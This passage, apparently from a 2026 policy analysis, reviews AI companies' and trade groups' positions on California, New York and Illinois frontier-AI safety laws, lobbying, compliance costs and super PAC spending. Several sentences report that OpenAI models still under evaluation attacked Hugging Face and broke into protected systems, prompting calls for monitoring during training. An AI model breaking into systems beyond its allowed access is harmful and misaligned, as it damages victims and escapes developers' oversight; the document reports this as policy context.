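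| OpenAI | Lobbied against SB 53 (2025), endorsed SB 315 (May 2026), says it has supported all three (September 2026) | Yes (June 2026) | Yes (March 2025), and later only once a federal framework exists (June 2026) |
| Google | Unclear; opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Yes (March 2025) | Yes, for frontier models (March 2025) |
| Meta | Unclear; opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Yes, including licensing (September 2023) | Unclear |
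| xAI | Unclear; publishes the frameworks SB 53 requires | Unclear | Unclear; has sued over two other state AI laws |

Some of these positions are old. Google gave its views in comments on the White House's AI plan, six months before SB 53 became law. In 2023, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* backed a Senate proposal for an independent body that would license AI models. Licensing would burden developers far more than any of the state disclosure laws. Microsoft may have changed its position since.

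xAI's frameworks show that it complies with SB 53, not that it likes the law. Its lawsuits against California's training-data law and Colorado's AI Act rest on the Constitution, so they don't reveal whether it wants a federal statute.

A trade association's views do not establish where its individual members stand. NetChoice, which opposed SB 315, states that its views are not necessarily those of its members.

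### Anthropic's support and what it wanted added

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, four days before the Assembly voted on the final text. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would rather have federal rules than "a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI development would not pause until Washington agreed. Its main argument was that, as models become more powerful, laboratories may be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals, and that a legal duty on all of them removes some of that temptation.

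The company also warned that the bill's compute threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, but California's legislators had just removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope.

In a June 2025 *New York Times* essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws then before Congress. But he wrote that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws once Congress adopted one.

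Anthropic supported SB 315 as well, including its audits. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state and local lobbying, said that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever", according to the Daily Herald. Anthropic claims it was the first laboratory to back the bill, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

### How OpenAI changed its position

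In March 2025, OpenAI urged the federal government to preempt state AI laws, which it said risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025).

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the proposal in a letter to Governor Newsom titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane (2025) argued that national bodies could do reviews that "a state simply cannot do", and that Chinese companies would ignore state laws that slowed their American rivals. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code and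 had an agreement with CAISI, the federal testing centre, so it would have qualified immediately.

The letter described this as harmonisation, but *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds, objected that it was closer to substitution. For example, a developer might agree to let CAISI test its models for hacking ability. The agreement might not cover publishing a framework or reporting incidents, yet under OpenAI's proposal the developer would have met California's requirements on both. SB 53's interoperability provision is a much narrower version of the idea, limited to incident reports.

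OpenAI next supported SB 3444 in Illinois, a bill that would have largely protected developers from liability for catastrophes if they published safety documents. PPC Land reports that a member of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill and warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". Legal scholar Gabriel Weil told Fortune (2026) that the disclosure duty was "a very weak requirement" for "near total protection from liability". Lehane later told WIRED that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never backed the liability shield. That is hard to reconcile with testifying for a bill best known for the shield, but the change of position seems real. In its federal proposal in June, OpenAI wrote that liability rules should not contain "blanket safe harbors".

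By then OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, the bill that passed.

### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls OpenAI's current strategy "reverse federalism". POLITICO, which interviewed him in May 2026, described it as a backup plan for a deadlocked Congress, in which the company lobbies states for safety laws "that the industry can live with". The plan has four steps:

1. Several large states pass laws that closely match one another.
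2. Developers follow them everywhere, which creates a national standard in practice.
3. Congress turns that standard into a federal law and adds to it.
4. The federal law preempts state laws on the same risks.

OpenAI's statements to state legislators make it easy to miss that a federal law could replace state laws. When Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary praised the law in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* as a "playbook" for Congress and hoped for "a harmonized federal framework". She didn't mention that Illinois might then lose its own law, though OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had said so plainly a month earlier.

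OpenAI may be sincere, because the federal law it describes is stronger than the state laws. That law would keep the frameworks, incident reports and annual audits, and would require CAISI to test the most capable models before their release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The testing would therefore be a weak check if CAISI were understaffed.

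OpenAI's June proposal also limited mandatory reporting to critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face a month later were still under evaluation, so the proposal would probably not have covered that attack.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned states in July against "mission creep". He wanted them to stick to frameworks, incident reports and audits, and to leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts. The same objection would apply to California's AB 1, which would place evaluators inside laboratories.

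The Hugging Face attack changed what OpenAI asked of the states. In August, it called on California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to secure them better throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI also wants developers to be required to notify another organisation promptly if a model under development breaks into its protected systems. This would help future victims, but it wouldn't inform the state.

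By September, OpenAI was listing SB 53 among the laws it "has supported". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company endorsed four more California bills, including the two on independent assessors and AI auditors that Newsom later signed. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and attributed the change to the recent jump in model capabilities.

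### The trade associations' case

Most of the industry's organised opposition has come from trade associations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) registered as "oppose unless amended". *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that CCIA, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315 in Illinois even though the two best-known laboratories supported it.

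CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) warned of a "medley of compliance burdens," citing the two states' different reporting deadlines, casualty thresholds and penalties. The comparison was fair at the time, but New York's amendments have since removed or narrowed most of these differences.

Companies have a better case when they object to the volume of state AI legislation as a whole. Bloomberg Government counted more than 781 pending AI bills in March 2025. But MultiState finds that only a handful of bills each session deal with catastrophic risk, so preempting the three frontier laws would do almost nothing to reduce that volume.

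**Unclear standards.** NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that companies can't know how much human oversight is "meaningful". The statute doesn't specify whether a person must review every decision an AI system makes, or every tenth, or whether remote monitoring is enough. The term appears in the definition of catastrophic risk, so a cautious developer can solve the problem by covering borderline cases in its framework. NetChoice also criticized a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" risk, and asked whether a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable. The act Pritzker signed is a disclosure law and contains no such ban, though the question is a serious one for laws that regulate conduct.

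NetChoice objected mainly to the audits, because of the shortage of standards and qualified auditors. It asked legislators to remove the audit requirement or commission a study first. The NYU centre replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and suggested that Illinois's emergency agency issue guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

**Trade secrets.** Developers can redact trade secrets, but CCIA objects to their having to justify the redactions and would prefer that they not have to disclose such information at all. A justification can be as short as "details of our security systems", and without one, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. CCIA would have a stronger complaint about the confidential summaries for Cal OES, which SB 53 doesn't expressly allow developers to redact.

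**Open models.** CCIA argued that New York's original bill would expose developers of open models to lawsuits over uses they could neither see nor prevent, and that many projects would close or leave the state. The amendments removed the ban that caused most of this concern. CCIA also complained that SB 53 doesn't make clear whether a developer remains responsible for a model after someone else has substantially modified it. For example, if someone downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and uses it to kill 60 people, it is unclear whether the original developer has to report the incident. Legislators should add a sentence to the law to settle this.

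CCIA also objects that the laws don't cover small developers, whose models may be just as risky. Other opponents say the laws will severely harm small developers. These objections contradict each other when made about the same law, and CCIA describes the thresholds more accurately.

### What compliance costs

No known estimate of what the three laws cost a developer has a published method. CCIA has promoted an article's claim that federal preemption would yield a "$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend." That figure covers state AI regulation in general, including rules for the many businesses that use AI, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of laws whose main duties fall on a few laboratories.

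Anthropic's endorsement is better evidence of the cost of compliance, though it contains no figure. The company wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. If so, the extra cost is mostly for lawyers, record-keeping, state filings and, from 2028, the Illinois audit.

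Safeguards can burden a company far more than paperwork does. OpenAI said that securing its training and evaluation after the Hugging Face attack took "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". None of the three laws required this work, but the amendments OpenAI proposed in August might.

### The investors' case and the campaign money

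Venture capital firms invest in companies that mostly fall below the thresholds, so the three laws cost them little today. They worry more about future laws, because they hope their start-ups will one day earn more than $500 million a year, and by then a dozen states may have added their own duties. NetChoice argued that investors will discount a company's expected returns when they can't predict its compliance costs, and that talent and money will move to states with lighter regulation. Moving would do little to avoid these laws, because a developer in Texas that offers its model in Illinois still has to comply there.

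The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them.

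A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to an associated non-profit, on the condition that the money not go to elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of spending in his favour range from about $15 million for Public First alone to $19 million with other safety groups included. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, 42 percent of it for or against Bores.

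Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. The website NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts this as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against attributing the result simply to money. Lasher was already the favourite, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Lasher also promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Leading the Future will therefore probably still face a critic in Congress.

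The campaign may have been aimed more at other politicians than at Manhattan's voters. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal that legislators can expect attacks from one network if they regulate AI without consulting the industry, and help from the other if they champion safety. If so, the effect on state legislators will show only when they vote on the next round of bills.

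In the general election, the AI super PAC networks mostly avoided close races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, largely on safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, which started with about $100 million, has just over $20 million left. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

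OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against the man who wrote it. Brockman gave the money personally, and OpenAI may not share his politics. Still, a state legislator could reasonably give more weight to his millions in donations than to the company's endorsement.

### Whether large developers back the laws to burden rivals

Established companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford it and their competitors can't. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirements OpenAI proposed in August could create a "moat" against competitors. He cited the cost of teams, technology, internal policies and review committees. OpenAI had made the same point in its 2025 lobbying: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

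The existing laws cost smaller rivals too little for this to explain support for them. Start-ups below the compute threshold have no duties, and those above it but below the revenue threshold have only light ones, with no specified penalty.

The burden falls unevenly among companies above the revenue threshold. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is nearly 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold, and 0.025 percent for OpenAI, which takes in $20 billion a year. But a company training frontier models already spends far more on computing, so another $5 million is unlikely to drive it out of business. OpenAI's rivals that must write frameworks include Google, Meta and xAI, which can afford them.

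A more plausible self-interested motive is that a company prefers a weak law to a strong one. POLITICO's description of laws the industry can live with fits this, as does Lehane's call for states to limit themselves to three elements. The NYU centre also attributes the removal of New York's audits partly to heavy influence from the industry. On this account, developers helped to keep the laws cheap for everyone to comply with, rather than supporting them to hurt rivals. OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois and, since August, for stricter rules is some evidence against this account.

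Anthropic's argument about a level playing field is also self-interested, since a company that already publishes its safety tests benefits when its competitors have to publish theirs. The public benefits too. A company's self-interest is a good reason to read its proposed text carefully, but the rule may still be worth having.

The moat argument, that regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors, becomes stronger as the rules become more demanding. Continuous monitoring, high security and resident evaluators have large fixed costs, which are harder for a laboratory with 200 employees to bear than for one with 5,000. AB 1's lower compute threshold would also subject more companies to the rules. Legislators could limit the harm to smaller companies by scaling the duties to a model's capabilities, or by paying for evaluators through a fee proportional to revenue.

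### Calls for stronger federal rules in autumn 2026

On 3 September, the legislators behind all three state laws called on AI companies to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The state laws don't require such an agreement. The legislators wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but that the agreement should not replace legislation.

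Six days later, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before adjourning. It wanted common rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The rules would apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Accepting that others might help decide when to stop was a considerable change from June, when OpenAI wanted developers to keep the final decision on releases. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, giving both a further reason to look responsible.

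Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a federal law that would go well beyond disclosure. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

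At the end of November, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the government to regulate in its interest instead of the public's. The charge is more plausible against this plan than against SB 53, because a government that can block training can keep a newcomer out of the market altogether. Regulators who rely on the leading laboratories for technical advice might also come to see those laboratories' methods as the only safe ones.

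But the waiting period would mostly hurt whoever is ahead. Suppose one laboratory leads its nearest rival by three months and has a new model that would speed up its research considerably. If it had to wait 90 days before using the model, the rival could catch up. A company that wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose that rule unless it expected the government to grant it exceptions.
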